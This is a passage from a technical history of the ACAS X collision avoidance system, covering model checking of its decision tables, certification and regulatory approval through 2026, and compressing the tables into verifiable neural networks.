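With two seconds left and the aircraft level, the collision probability is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. The table's cost for the same state is 0.28 because it adds 0.12 of expected alert penalties. Replacing the sum with its largest term gives the most likely route to a collision, in which the aircraft stay level for a second and the pilot then fails to respond. This route has a probability of 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, which is three quarters of the collision risk.

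Analysts can also ask more complicated questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language. *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, 2014) covers its use on MDPs with PRISM, a widely used model checker. In PCTL, "P>0.1 [F NMAC]" means that the probability of eventually reaching an NMAC is above 10 per cent. One formula can contain another, so an analyst can ask for the probability that the system reaches a state in which it gives no alert although an NMAC is likely.

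### The prototype at NASA

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied this method at NASA's Ames Research Center. They had no access to the current version of ACAS X, so they rebuilt the 2011 prototype from Lincoln Laboratory's published report. In their model the aircraft are on a collision course, the time to loss of horizontal separation is known exactly, and the sensors are perfect. The model therefore covers the vertical table but not the horizontal one or the tracker.

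Relative altitude and the two vertical rates each take 21 values, the advisory and the pilot's response have 13 combinations, and the encounter lasts 40 seconds, which gives 4,815,720 states. The original prototype's 8.7 million states match a model with 23 advisory values to represent the fixed pilot delay and 41 values of tau.

PRISM could not handle even this model. It loaded a simplified version, but the researchers gave up after waiting ten minutes for it to convert the model into the form needed for analysis. PRISM also could not express the interpolation between cutpoints. They therefore wrote their own program, which they later extended under the name VeriCA. Because time only runs forwards, the program needs only the values for the second before to calculate those for the current second, so it keeps a fortieth of the results in memory. It also recalculates the transition probabilities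 whenever it needs them instead of storing them. With these changes and 12 processor cores, the researchers could analyse models with hundreds of millions of states.

The main finding was that the risk depended heavily on how quickly the pilot responded. From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 6.92 in 10,000. Among encounters in which the pilot always responded at once, the highest probability from any starting state was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the calculated risk therefore comes from the assumption that pilots respond after a random delay, and an error in that assumption would matter far more than a small error in the table. Estimating a probability as small as 2.3 in 100 million by plain simulation, with a 10 per cent error, would take more than four billion encounters from a single starting state.

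When the pilot responds promptly, the rare failures require unfavourable manoeuvres by the intruder. In the most likely failure, the ownship is climbing steeply and would pass well above the intruder, but then the intruder starts to climb too. With 15 seconds left, ACAS X advises the ownship to descend, just as the intruder's climb rate begins to fall. The aircraft end up 100 feet apart, which counts as an NMAC in the model.

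The researchers also found a region where the system stays silent although a collision is imminent. If both aircraft are level, less than 100 feet apart in altitude and within about 12 seconds of meeting, the encounter is certain to reach a state with no advisory and an NMAC probability above 10 per cent. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute the silence to the penalties. Shortly before the aircraft meet, an advisory may have almost no chance of helping, so the optimiser avoids the alert penalty by not issuing one. With five seconds left, even a pilot who responds at once gains only about 86 feet in a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. But a crew could easily take silence to mean there is no danger. The most exposed starting state had only a 0.3 per cent chance of leading to such a situation.

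A third problem was the split advisory, in which ACAS X issues an alert, withdraws it and then issues another. In one example it advised a climb for two seconds, went silent, and advised a descent a second later. The researchers suspect that the penalties encourage this. In the 2011 prototype, the penalty for a direct reversal is 0.01, while a second of silence followed by a new alert has a net penalty of 0.0099 because silence earns a reward of 0.0001. The optimiser can therefore avoid the reversal penalty by briefly switching the advisory off.

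### The grid changes the risk

Model checking has no sampling error, but its answer is exact only for the chain, which, unlike real aircraft, moves only between grid points. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou measured the effect of this difference by evaluating the controller from the 2011 report in several ways.

| How they evaluated the controller | Altitude step | States | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
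|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking, coarser grid | 50 ft | 36 million | 4.85 |
| Model checking, finer grid | 10 ft | 1.07 billion | 2.90 |
| Simulation without a grid | None | Not applicable | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The coarser grid nearly doubles the risk. Most of the difference probably comes from interpolation. Suppose one aircraft closes on another vertically at a steady 1,000 feet per minute, or 16.7 feet per second. On a 50-foot grid, the chain has to move it either 50 feet each second, with probability one third, or not at all. After 40 seconds the aircraft has moved the correct 667 feet on average, but its position has a standard deviation of about 150 feet when it should have none. On a 10-foot grid the standard deviation is about 30 feet. This artificial scatter can carry aircraft back into danger after an advisory has separated them.

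In these experiments a coarse grid overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it, but the researchers warn that this is not guaranteed. Simulation is also limited, because they needed 38.8 million simulated encounters to get the narrow range in the table, and that range is for an average over starting states, not for each one.

The grid also affects the optimisation. When the researchers recomputed the table on finer grids with the original penalties, the new controllers issued significantly fewer alerts but had a significantly higher probability of an NMAC. They still scored better on the expected total of penalties and rewards, which is the quantity being optimised. On a coarse grid, scatter makes encounters look more dangerous, so an alert looks more worthwhile. A penalty that suits one grid may therefore be wrong for another.

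To solve this, the researchers specified the performance they wanted, such as a maximum NMAC probability and alert rate, and had a program search for penalties that achieve it. Each set of penalties produces one controller, and the best achievable combinations of safety and alerts form a convex curve, or a surface if there are more than two criteria. The program starts with the extremes, such as the safest controller and the one that never alerts. It then tries new penalties where the curve could still contain a better controller, until it finds one that meets the target or proves that none exists. In principle the search could take exponentially long, but little more than 100 controllers were enough at the resolutions tested. Calculating all the curves took about two days.

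Finer altitude steps helped much more than finer steps in vertical rate. Reducing the altitude step from 100 to 33 feet, and choosing new penalties to match, lowered the simulated risk from about 2.6 to 2.1 NMACs per 10,000 encounters. With 20-foot steps the risk rose to 2.3. When the researchers evaluated both controllers on a 50-foot grid, one with finer steps in all three variables was better than the original on every criterion, but on the 10-foot grid it issued slightly more alerts than the original. They concluded that designers should make the final comparison between controllers by simulation.

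The verification group at Johns Hopkins did similar work as part of the official programme. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) models the aircraft and ACAS X as a Markov chain. For every state, the group calculated the probability of an NMAC or of an undesirable sequence of advisories, and the most likely way for it to happen. They then confirmed many of their observations in a more detailed simulation of the full system.

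### When the system does not know the state

In flight, ACAS X has only a belief state, and the toy system shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example with one second left, the aircraft are level with probability 0.7 and the ownship is below with probability 0.3. QMDP issues no advisory, and the collision probability is 0.45. If the system had the true position, it would advise a climb only when the aircraft were level, and the collision probability would be 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.17, which is the figure that a check assuming a known state would give.

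To calculate the real figure for a whole encounter, an analyst has to track the system's belief as well as the true state, because the system can issue different advisories in the same true state. Every new measurement changes the belief, and with noisy measurements the belief may never return to an earlier value, so the set of beliefs to check may be infinite.

POMDPs are hard to verify in general. If an encounter can last indefinitely, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. This is true even if the system receives no observations, because a policy is then just a sequence of actions and the question is equivalent to an undecidable one about probabilistic automata. If the time limit is no longer than the number of states, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory,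 but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

These results are about finding or ruling out a policy, whereas ACAS X already has one, and its table looks only 40 seconds ahead. The risk of that policy is therefore computable in principle, at least if the sensors can give only finitely many readings. The obstacle is the number of possible sensor histories. Even if each second's reading could take only three values, there would be 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, histories over 40 seconds.

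The tracker reduces each history to an estimate, so an analyst could add the estimate to the state instead. Adding estimates of the three vertical variables on the same grid would expand the 4.8-million-state model to about 45 billion states, some 40 times as many as the largest grid in the table above. That might be manageable, but the prototype also represents its horizontal belief with 13 weighted samples. Even if six numbers with 20 values each were enough to summarise those samples, the grid would grow by another factor of 64 million, even without counting the true horizontal positions.

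### Approximating the belief

One workaround is to calculate results for a finite grid of beliefs and interpolate between them. If probabilities vary in steps of one tenth, a problem with three states has 66 grid beliefs, one with ten states has 92,378, and one with 100 states has about 43 trillion. Tools therefore usually explore only the beliefs the system can reach from its starting point, and bound the effect of the rest.

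Giving the system perfect information cannot raise its cost, so the cost in the known-state table is a lower bound on the true cost. The cost of any policy that uses only the available measurements is an upper bound. In the earlier example with two seconds left and no further measurements, these bounds are 0.235 and 0.325. If the bounds are too far apart to be useful, the tool explores more beliefs.

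The lower bound applies to the total cost, not to the probability of an NMAC. Uncertainty may lead ACAS X to alert more often in some situations, which could reduce NMACs. The NMAC probability from a known-state check is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on that of the complete system.

PRISM now accepts POMDPs, and so does Storm, a newer model checker. Researchers usually test these methods on problems much smaller than the 2011 prototype. Recent work also deals with uncertainty in the transition probabilities. Badings (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis that classical algorithms often need precise probabilities, which are hard to obtain for complex systems, and develops methods for models with uncertain ones. In the toy system, if the chance that a pilot fails to respond is between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of exactly 0.2, the collision probability from the level state with two seconds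 left is between 0.10 and 0.22. A calculation like this would suit ACAS X's pilot model, on which the NASA results depend heavily, but it would not remove the difficulty with beliefs.

The usual way to test a complete system is to run it with sampled noise. Lee and colleagues point out that sampling can use the real software, while exhaustive methods scale poorly to large state spaces. But their stress tests of ACAS X left out sensor noise, so even simulating the real program may not test how it behaves when its belief is wrong.

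Stroeve, Blom and colleagues argue in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems* that existing validation methods account for sensor noise and differences between pilots only to a limited extent. Simulations with sensor errors often produce higher NMAC probabilities than the conventional estimates, and pilot performance affects the results much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

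Later proofs, such as those of Kouskoulas and colleagues, allow for limited sensor errors but do not give the probability that the belief-weighted choice leads to an NMAC. Exhaustive checking of ACAS X has mainly covered the table with a known state, and the evidence about the tracker and the averaging comes mostly from simulation.

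## How the table became a standard, and what regulators approve, 2018 to 2026

Besides proofs and simulations, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, needed a series of decisions by several bodies. Most of these decisions relied on one committee's judgement of the logic. The committee agreed on the complete decision logic and published it, with its tables, as a standard, which aviation authorities then adopted for equipment. The optimised policy therefore goes through one main review, followed by a narrower review of each product, in which the manufacturer has to show that its unit does what the standard describes.

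### Who approves what

Special Committee 147 of RTCA and Working Group 75 of EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, write the standard in joint meetings. They published it in October 2018 as a set of minimum operational performance standards (MOPS), numbered DO-385 in the United States and ED-256 in Europe. EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), the catalogue page for the current revision, describes two volumes. The first contains the requirements, and the second, the Algorithm Design Description, specifies the algorithms but leaves the programming language and hardware to manufacturers. This volume covers the tracking software as well as the module that chooses advisories, so the committees' review included parts of ACAS X that most of the formal proofs left out. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023) gives the length as 1,215 pages.

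| Body | What it decides | Decision on ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| RTCA and EUROCAE committees | The logic, the tables and the tests | DO-385/ED-256, October 2018; revision A, 2023 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether the system meets the international standard | Amendment 91, March 2022 |
| FAA | The US equipment standard | TSO-C219, February 2020, later replaced by TSO-C219a |
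| EASA | The European equipment standard | ETSO-C219a, 2025 |
| European Commission | Which systems aircraft may carry in European airspace | Regulation 2025/343, February 2025 |

A manufacturer applies to the FAA or EASA for authorisation under the equipment standard, called a technical standard order (TSO) in the United States and an ETSO in Europe. Installation in each type of aircraft needs separate approval.

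According to the scope statement of DO-385, which GlobalSpec reproduces, every unit must meet the requirements that let it work with other aircraft's equipment, but a manufacturer may replace other parts of the published design if it provides evidence of equivalent performance. In principle, a manufacturer could store or calculate the advice differently, but it would then have to show equivalence instead of copying a design that the committee has already reviewed.

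The committee works by consensus. Members submit written comments on a draft, including formal objections, and the chair asks whether anyone opposes each decision. More than 60 people attended the December 2019 meeting, according to its minutes (RTCA, 2019). They came from the FAA, EASA, EUROCONTROL, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that checked the tables, and companies such as Honeywell, Garmin, Thales and Boeing. RTCA posts the minutes online, and anyone can buy the standard, although EUROCAE charges non-members €1,000 for revision A.

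The FAA's programme office ran the development of ACAS X, one of its engineers co-chaired the committee, and its certification staff wrote the TSO. The European evaluation, in which EUROCONTROL used different simulators and traffic data, was therefore the most independent check on the system as a whole.

### How the software rules treat a table

In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation to equipment manufacturers, Maggard (2023) explains how the agency classifies failures. An incorrect resolution advisory is a hazardous failure, as is one that is missing or comes too late. A false advisory, issued when there is no threat, is a major failure, one class lower. Older TCAS standards listed only the loss of the alerting function. The FAA became stricter after a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided over Brazil in 2006. The Embraer's crew had not noticed that their transponder and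 TCAS were not operating, so neither aircraft received an advisory.

Software that could cause an incorrect advisory, or the loss of advisories with no warning to the crew, has to meet Level B of DO-178C, the aviation industry's rules for developing airborne software. Level B is the second strictest of five levels. The FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than it normally would at this level, because pilots looking out of the window and air traffic controllers also protect the aircraft.

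Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, trace the code to those requirements and test it against them. At Level B they must also show that their tests have taken every decision in the code both ways, which is called decision coverage or branch coverage. This is useful for hand-written rules like those of TCAS because most of them are branches in the code, so measuring coverage reveals rules that no test has triggered.

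With a table, most of the behaviour is in the numbers, and the code that reads them has few branches. The toy system with three positions needs only one decision, which is to advise a climb if its cost is lower than the cost of no advisory. Two tests with one second left cover that decision completely. In the level position the answer is a climb, and in the position below it is no advisory. If a copying error changed the cost of a climb from 0.30 to 0.03 in the row for two seconds left and the ownship above, the system would advise a needless climb there, but both tests would still pass with full branch coverage.

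Tests of the real table leave far more entries unread. In run 13, the system uses eight cutpoints to interpolate between altitudes and the two vertical rates, and repeats this for each of the 41 values of tau. For one advisory state, one decision reads about 330 of the vertical table's 38 million points. A hundred tests that covered every branch would read at most about 33,000 points, less than 0.1 per cent of the table.

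DO-178C has a separate category, the parameter data item, for such data. It is a set of values that changes how software behaves without changing the program, and that developers manage separately. They must show that the file containing these values is correct and complete. They can verify it separately from the program if they have shown that the program correctly handles any file with the right structure. Otherwise they must test the two together. The ACAS X tables probably fall into this category. A "pdif table" is among the files that, according to the RTCA minutes, manufacturers could request from the FAA's programme office, and the abbreviation most likely stands for parameter data item file.

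The natural way to check an ACAS X table file is to compare it with the one the committee approved. A manufacturer can therefore argue that its unit gives the approved advice if tests show that the program reads and combines the numbers as the standard describes, and a comparison shows that the numbers in the unit are the published ones. To catch later corruption, the unit can recalculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the stored value. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random errors. A table a hundred times larger would take longer to compare, but the argument would be the same. The argument does not show that the advice is good, which is the committee's responsibility.

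The tests of the program take more work. The standard comes with a test suite, which Ruy Brandao of Honeywell, one of the committee's chairs, called "always the long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest part of the project (RTCA, minutes of March 2020). He expected manufacturers to keep finding things to correct in the tests after the formal comment period for a new standard. This had already happened with ACAS Xa, whose first amendment, published eleven months after the standard, changed requirements and tests to correct problems found during the first implementations (EUROCAE, *ED-256 Ch. 1*, 2019).

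### The European evaluation

The first European study, from January to May 2019, was inconclusive. A second study produced results in late November, and Garfield Dean of EUROCONTROL presented them to the committee on 5 December. The analysts had tested ACAS Xa on encounter models of European traffic and on 12 months of radar data from each of six air traffic control organisations, using three simulators that the US team had not used.

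The main results favoured ACAS Xa, and most of the safety comparisons were statistically significant. Results on two established sets of encounters were also positive and comparable with the FAA's. ACAS Xa issued fewer advisories, but the radar recordings exaggerated this advantage. Many of the recorded pilots had already responded to a TCAS advisory, and their manoeuvres sometimes removed the need for an ACAS Xa advisory in the replay. The analysts estimated that this bias was smaller than the benefit, and artificial encounters without the bias also showed fewer advisories.

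ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS on some secondary measures, including reversals and altitude crossings, although the FAA's 2018 figures had shown it producing about half as many of both on US data. It also more often made aircraft deviate by more than 300 feet. In a set of 100 very close encounters, TCAS issued at least one resolution advisory every time, but ACAS Xa issued none in eight of them. Bill Booth, the European chairman, questioned whether that measure deserved its high priority. The contrast with the US figures for reversals and crossings is harder to dismiss, and suggests that ACAS Xa's advantages on these measures depend on the traffic.

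The work was also unfinished. Ten days before the meeting, the consultancy Egis had found that ACAS Xa did significantly worse against unequipped intruders than in the FAA's simulations of similar encounters, and the cause was still unknown. The day before the meeting, the analysts had found a problem with their importance sampling. Dean still concluded that the evidence was strong enough for ICAO to go ahead with its amendment. He recommended monitoring the operational effects of several behaviours, including the missing alerts in very close encounters.

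### Changing the table after publication

At the same meeting, Michael Owen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented a weakness in the published logic. ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS overall and in each broad altitude band, but did worse in a narrow group of low-altitude encounters in which aircraft were climbing fast. The broad bands had hidden the problem. Results from one of the European encounter sets had helped prompt the search that found it.

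The proposed correction, CP001, changed the offline table, added an online cost and adjusted the logic for issuing low-altitude alerts in two places. In simulations, it reduced NMACs in the problem encounters with no notable loss elsewhere. The committee accepted it in principle that day, and the FAA included it when it issued TSO-C219 twelve weeks later, on 28 February 2020. The corrected reversal logic in TCAS had taken eight years from the discovery of the fault, but the two periods are not fully comparable, because the twelve weeks cover only the approval and not the search or the redesign. Still, the designers could fix part of the fault by recomputing a table, and the FAA could issue the new files with an equipment standard that it was already preparing.

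A later correction, CP002, was more contentious. It addressed behaviour that the first European validation had found, and in November 2022 the committee had to decide whether to include it in revision A. The minutes from RTCA (2022) report two analyses. EUROCONTROL found that CP002 reduced the NMACs caused by the system's own advice in low-altitude encounters with high vertical rates. It also halved the number of encounters in which an instruction to level off led to an altitude crossing. But it seemed to cause more NMACs in a group of encounters known as SA01, especially when one crew ignored its advisory. This result was sensitive because SA01 is the European label for the reversal weakness that TCAS showed at Überlingen.

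Margarete Groll of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported a similar pattern but weighed it differently. In her team's simulations, the gain in the encounters CP002 was meant to improve was much larger than the small losses elsewhere, and ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS with or without the change. The disagreement depended partly on EUROCONTROL's new model of SA01 encounters, which still needed validation. Dean expected collecting the necessary radar data to take at least a year.

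EASA could not wait that long, because it needed a finished standard by July 2023 so that its rule could refer to a single document instead of one with separate amendments. Dean proposed leaving CP002 out for the time being, and the committee agreed without objection. Neal Suchy, the FAA's programme manager for ACAS X, abstained. He pointed out that the change had come from the European validation and that, without it, the behaviour it was meant to correct would remain. The committee also deferred three smaller changes. Two concerned extremely rare situations, and the third had no effect on how the system works.

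The committee approved revision A knowing that the logic still had faults, because the system was safer overall than TCAS. Doubt about an encounter model, rather than the work of recomputing the table, delayed CP002. A complete proof of the table would not have established how often SA01 encounters occur in European airspace.

### Permission to fly, and the position in 2026

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, accepted ACAS X in March 2022 after consulting governments. Most comments in the 57 replies were broadly supportive. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) allows ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 and refers to DO-385 and ED-256 for details. The covering letter to governments cites a reduction of about 20 per cent in the probability of an NMAC, in line with the US simulations. The amendment sets functional requirements, such as how units coordinate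 and what they broadcast, and leaves the table to the industry standard.

Permission in Europe took longer, mainly for reasons unrelated to the table. European law specifically required large aircraft to carry TCAS version 7.1, so ACAS Xa could not replace it until the law changed. Kevin Hallworth of EASA told the committee in March 2020 that he expected ACAS Xa to become the de facto standard. But changing the law was a low priority, because TCAS was working adequately and the European Commission had decided to concentrate on rules that were not working. Hallworth thought the process might take five years, but said this might be pessimistic.

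According to Maggard, the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022. Manufacturers could keep producing their approved models, but any new design would have to be an ACAS Xa unit, which airlines could not yet use in Europe. When Maggard presented in September 2023, no manufacturer had applied for authorisation under TSO-C219. The European restriction probably explains much of this, since few airlines would want equipment they could not use there.

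EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment*, published in May 2023, set out proposals for the law, the equipment standard and the rules for installing the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to version 7.1. The regulation applies to turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, and to smaller aircraft whose owners install such a system voluntarily. It took effect on 10 March 2025, almost five years after Hallworth's estimate.

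The equipment standards now also reflect revision A. EASA's *CS-ETSO Amendment 18* (2025) created ETSO-C219a as part of a regular update to align European equipment standards with the FAA's. The FAA's web page *Aircraft Wake Turbulence* (2024) has a collision avoidance section, updated on 29 September 2025, that lists TSO-C219a and DO-385A as current. The FAA confirms there that it permits ACAS Xa in US airspace. It also still permits TCAS version 7.0, which had the reversal weakness at Überlingen, while Europe requires version 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

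Airlines may therefore fly with ACAS Xa in both the United States and Europe. It is less clear how many do, because neither the FAA page nor the European regulation names an authorised unit or gives the number of aircraft that carry one. The rules for manufacturers have changed since 2023, when there were no applications, but permission alone does not show that airlines have installed the system.

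Wider use of ACAS X would improve the monitoring data. Older units usually broadcast a current resolution advisory every eight seconds, while ACAS X units do so every second. For a single intruder, the message also records whether the system withheld the advisory from the crew, so ground analysts can see some of the cases in which ACAS X did not alert.

### Versions for parallel runways, drones and helicopters

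ACAS Xo is a set of extra modes for ACAS Xa. A crew that is approaching a parallel runway or keeping another aircraft in sight can designate the other aircraft, so that the system applies different alerting criteria to it or does not alert about it. The modes address one of the oldest sources of nuisance alerts. One standard covers both Xa and Xo.

ACAS Xu is for larger unmanned aircraft and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The committee released the draft Xu standard for comment in March 2020. An unmanned aircraft must also stay well clear of other traffic, which the pilot of an ordinary aircraft does partly by eye. The Xu standard therefore depends on another RTCA standard, DO-365, for equipment that detects and avoids traffic. Engineers comparing the two drafts listed 103 problems in surveillance and 128 in alerting and guidance, and in March 2020 they were still checking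 the solutions to about half of them. The problems included differences in definitions and timing, which a perfect decision table would not have fixed.

Validation was also harder for ACAS Xu, because there was little data on unmanned aircraft in controlled airspace. European reviewers questioned whether the evidence covered their airspace. Stuart Searight, the FAA's co-chairman, replied that the committee did not have to validate the system for airspace or operations that the standard excluded. An approved standard is therefore evidence only for the conditions it covers, and any other use needs new evidence. The European regulation of 2025 exempts unmanned aircraft from its requirement to carry ACAS.

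Two further versions are for small drones (ACAS sXu) and for helicopters and air taxis (ACAS Xr). In 2023, Maggard described Xu, sXu and Xr as at different stages of development. The FAA has also issued equipment standards for detect-and-avoid systems and their radars, including a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

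### The Potomac collision

In January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines CRJ700 collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held hearings on the accident that summer. *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* (Zoldi, 2025) describes an MIT simulation that reproduced the accident's geometry and compared several collision avoidance systems. Only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision, and it also alerted earliest and kept the aircraft farthest apart.

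This result needs some caution because Zoldi's article promotes products from Sagetech, which sells ACAS X equipment. A simulation of one known accident also does not show how often the same logic would alert when helicopters pass safely beneath arriving airliners, which affects whether crews would accept it. Zoldi also reports that every pilot in NASA's simulator studies of ACAS Xr followed its advisories in time and that no NMACs occurred, but pilots who know they are in a test may respond faster than usual. The article attributes the system's logic to machine learning, although the ACAS X tables come from dynamic programming.

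Fitting the airliner with ACAS Xa instead of TCAS would probably not have helped. Under ICAO's standard, both systems may issue only traffic advisories when the aircraft is less than 1,000 feet above the ground. An airliner on a normal three-degree approach is about 320 feet up when it is a nautical mile from the runway. ACAS X limits its advice in stages as an aircraft descends, first ruling out stronger descents, then all descents, and finally all resolution advisories. TCAS stops even traffic advisories below 500 feet.

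These limits exist because a sudden instruction to manoeuvre near the ground can be dangerous, and because aircraft near airports routinely pass close to each other. Designers set the limits outside the optimised table, so no improvement to the table's entries could have produced a resolution advisory for the airliner. Protection at that height would have to come from a system with different limits, such as one on the helicopter, or from giving the crews information earlier.

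Congress has concentrated on giving crews information earlier. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require many aircraft to carry receivers for ADS-B, the signals in which aircraft broadcast their position. ACAS Xa already uses these broadcasts, after checking them against its own interrogations. A receiver with a cockpit display can show a crew nearby aircraft at any height, including below the altitude at which collision avoidance systems stop giving instructions.

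## Replacing the table with a small neural network, 2016 to 2020

ACAS Xu needs a much bigger table than the airliner version because it also advises turns. In an early prototype, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Engineers discarded grid points in areas where the values changed smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller and left 120 million points. Each point holds a cost for each of five advisories. One is "clear of conflict", meaning no manoeuvre is needed, and the others are left and right turns that are either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). That makes 600 million numbers, or 2.4 GB.

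Although modern computers can easily hold 2.4 GB, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a system that would run on computers already in service. They had no formal limit but judged that anything under 120 MB would fit. The airliner table had avoided this problem because many of its entries are identical, so it compresses easily.

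### Fitting the table into a few megabytes

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), sponsored by the FAA, describes the first attempts to compress the table. One method, called origami compression, relies on left and right turns mirroring each other and on many parts of the table being nearly the same. The 2018 paper adds decision trees, which group situations by a series of yes-or-no questions and store one average answer for each group.

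| Representation | Size | Grid points where the best advisory changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | None |
| Origami, most faithful version | 813 MB | 0.3% |
| Origami, smallest version | 173 MB | 11.6% |
| Decision tree | Up to 100 MB | More than 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2% |

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes its inputs through several layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. The researchers gave the network the seven variables that describe an encounter and adjusted about 600,000 weights until its five outputs were close to the table's five costs. This took four days on four graphics processors.

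The usual way to train such a network is to minimise the squared error, but this can change the advice. Suppose the table gives a left turn a cost of 0.10 and a right turn a cost of 0.12, so it advises the left turn. A network that outputs 0.12 and 0.11 would advise the right turn instead, while one that outputs 0.08 and 0.13 has the same squared error and would still advise the left turn. The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises the network more for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of any other. The network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories with this loss, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with ordinary squared error.

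The network predicts the cost of each advisory because ACAS X averages costs over its belief state before it chooses an advisory. Training the network to predict only the best advisory would have been easier, but would not have supplied these costs.

### The copy against the original

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of an NMAC was 0.0127 per cent with the network and 0.0155 per cent with the table. The network also alerted and reversed its advice slightly less often. The network can outperform the table it approximates because the prototype uses the values of the nearest grid point, so the table's advice changes in steps, while the network's changes smoothly. In one encounter, the network advised a turn a little sooner than the table and avoided an NMAC.

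The improvement is not firmly established. If every encounter had equal weight, the figures would correspond to about 190 and 230 NMACs, and the difference would be only about twice its statistical uncertainty. Julian and colleagues also note that the encounters concentrate on near misses, so they do not show whether the network would alert less in ordinary traffic.

The network was also about 50 times slower than the table. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders at once, which requires hundreds of evaluations every second. The researchers therefore split the problem into 45 parts, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of tau, and trained a small network for each. Only one has to run for any given state. Together the 45 networks use about as much memory as the single large one, and they run 3 per cent faster than the table.

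The gain in speed reduced quality, and the researchers needed two fixes to restore it. They measured the results on 10 million encounters, using a revised table they had tuned to avoid split advisories.

| Version | NMAC probability | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 0.01472% | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 0.01846% | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
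| After the first repair | 0.01564% | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After both repairs | 0.01451% | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first repair dealt with a sudden jump in the table. The designers had added a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and the penalty stopped abruptly at that distance. A small network represents jumps badly, and fitting this one made its values less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back afterwards with a short calculation.

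For the second repair, the researchers added the online costs to the table before working out which advisory the network should treat as best. These costs are meant to decide between advisories with similar scores, but the asymmetric loss had led the network to widen the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the costs were often too small to change the choice.

The final networks differed from the table by 1.4 per cent on NMACs, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance, but they still issued 16 per cent more reversals. The second repair also makes the networks depend on a particular set of online costs. Engineers can adjust these costs separately with a table, but a large adjustment might require new networks.

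Irfan, Julian and colleagues later used the same method for small drones. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, they compressed a 2 GB table for an early ACAS sXu prototype into 50 networks that occupy 792 kB. The networks' best advisory matches the table's in 94.4 per cent of states.

### Checking infinitely many inputs

All the evidence so far comes from simulation. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that simulations cover a finite number of encounters, and that a network is a complicated continuous function whose outputs are hard to predict.

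The table is much easier to check exhaustively than the network. The prototype uses the nearest grid point, so every possible situation gets one of 120 million sets of costs. To check a rule such as "always alert when an intruder is close and directly ahead", a program only has to read the entries that the rule covers. The network is a thousand times smaller, but it can give a different output for each of infinitely many inputs, so no program can check them one by one.

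The way round this depends on the function inside each unit. The networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

If the incoming total is positive, the unit is on and passes the total through unchanged, and if it is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. The unit is linear in either state, so once a program has fixed every unit as on or off, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method, can then determine whether any input satisfies them.

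A network with one input *x* and two units is enough to show this. The first unit calculates max(0, *x*), the second calculates max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs for which this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | *x* ≥ 0 | *x* |
| Off | On | *x* ≤ 0 | −*x* |
| On | On | *x* = 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | *x* = 0 | 0 |

Suppose the property to prove is that an input between 0 and 1 never gives an output above 1. The program searches each row for a violation. In the first row, a violation would require an *x* that is at most 1 and also greater than 1, which is impossible. In the other rows, the only allowed input is 0, which gives an output of 0. Because all four searches fail, the property holds for every input between 0 and 1. A successful search would have produced a specific input that violates the property.

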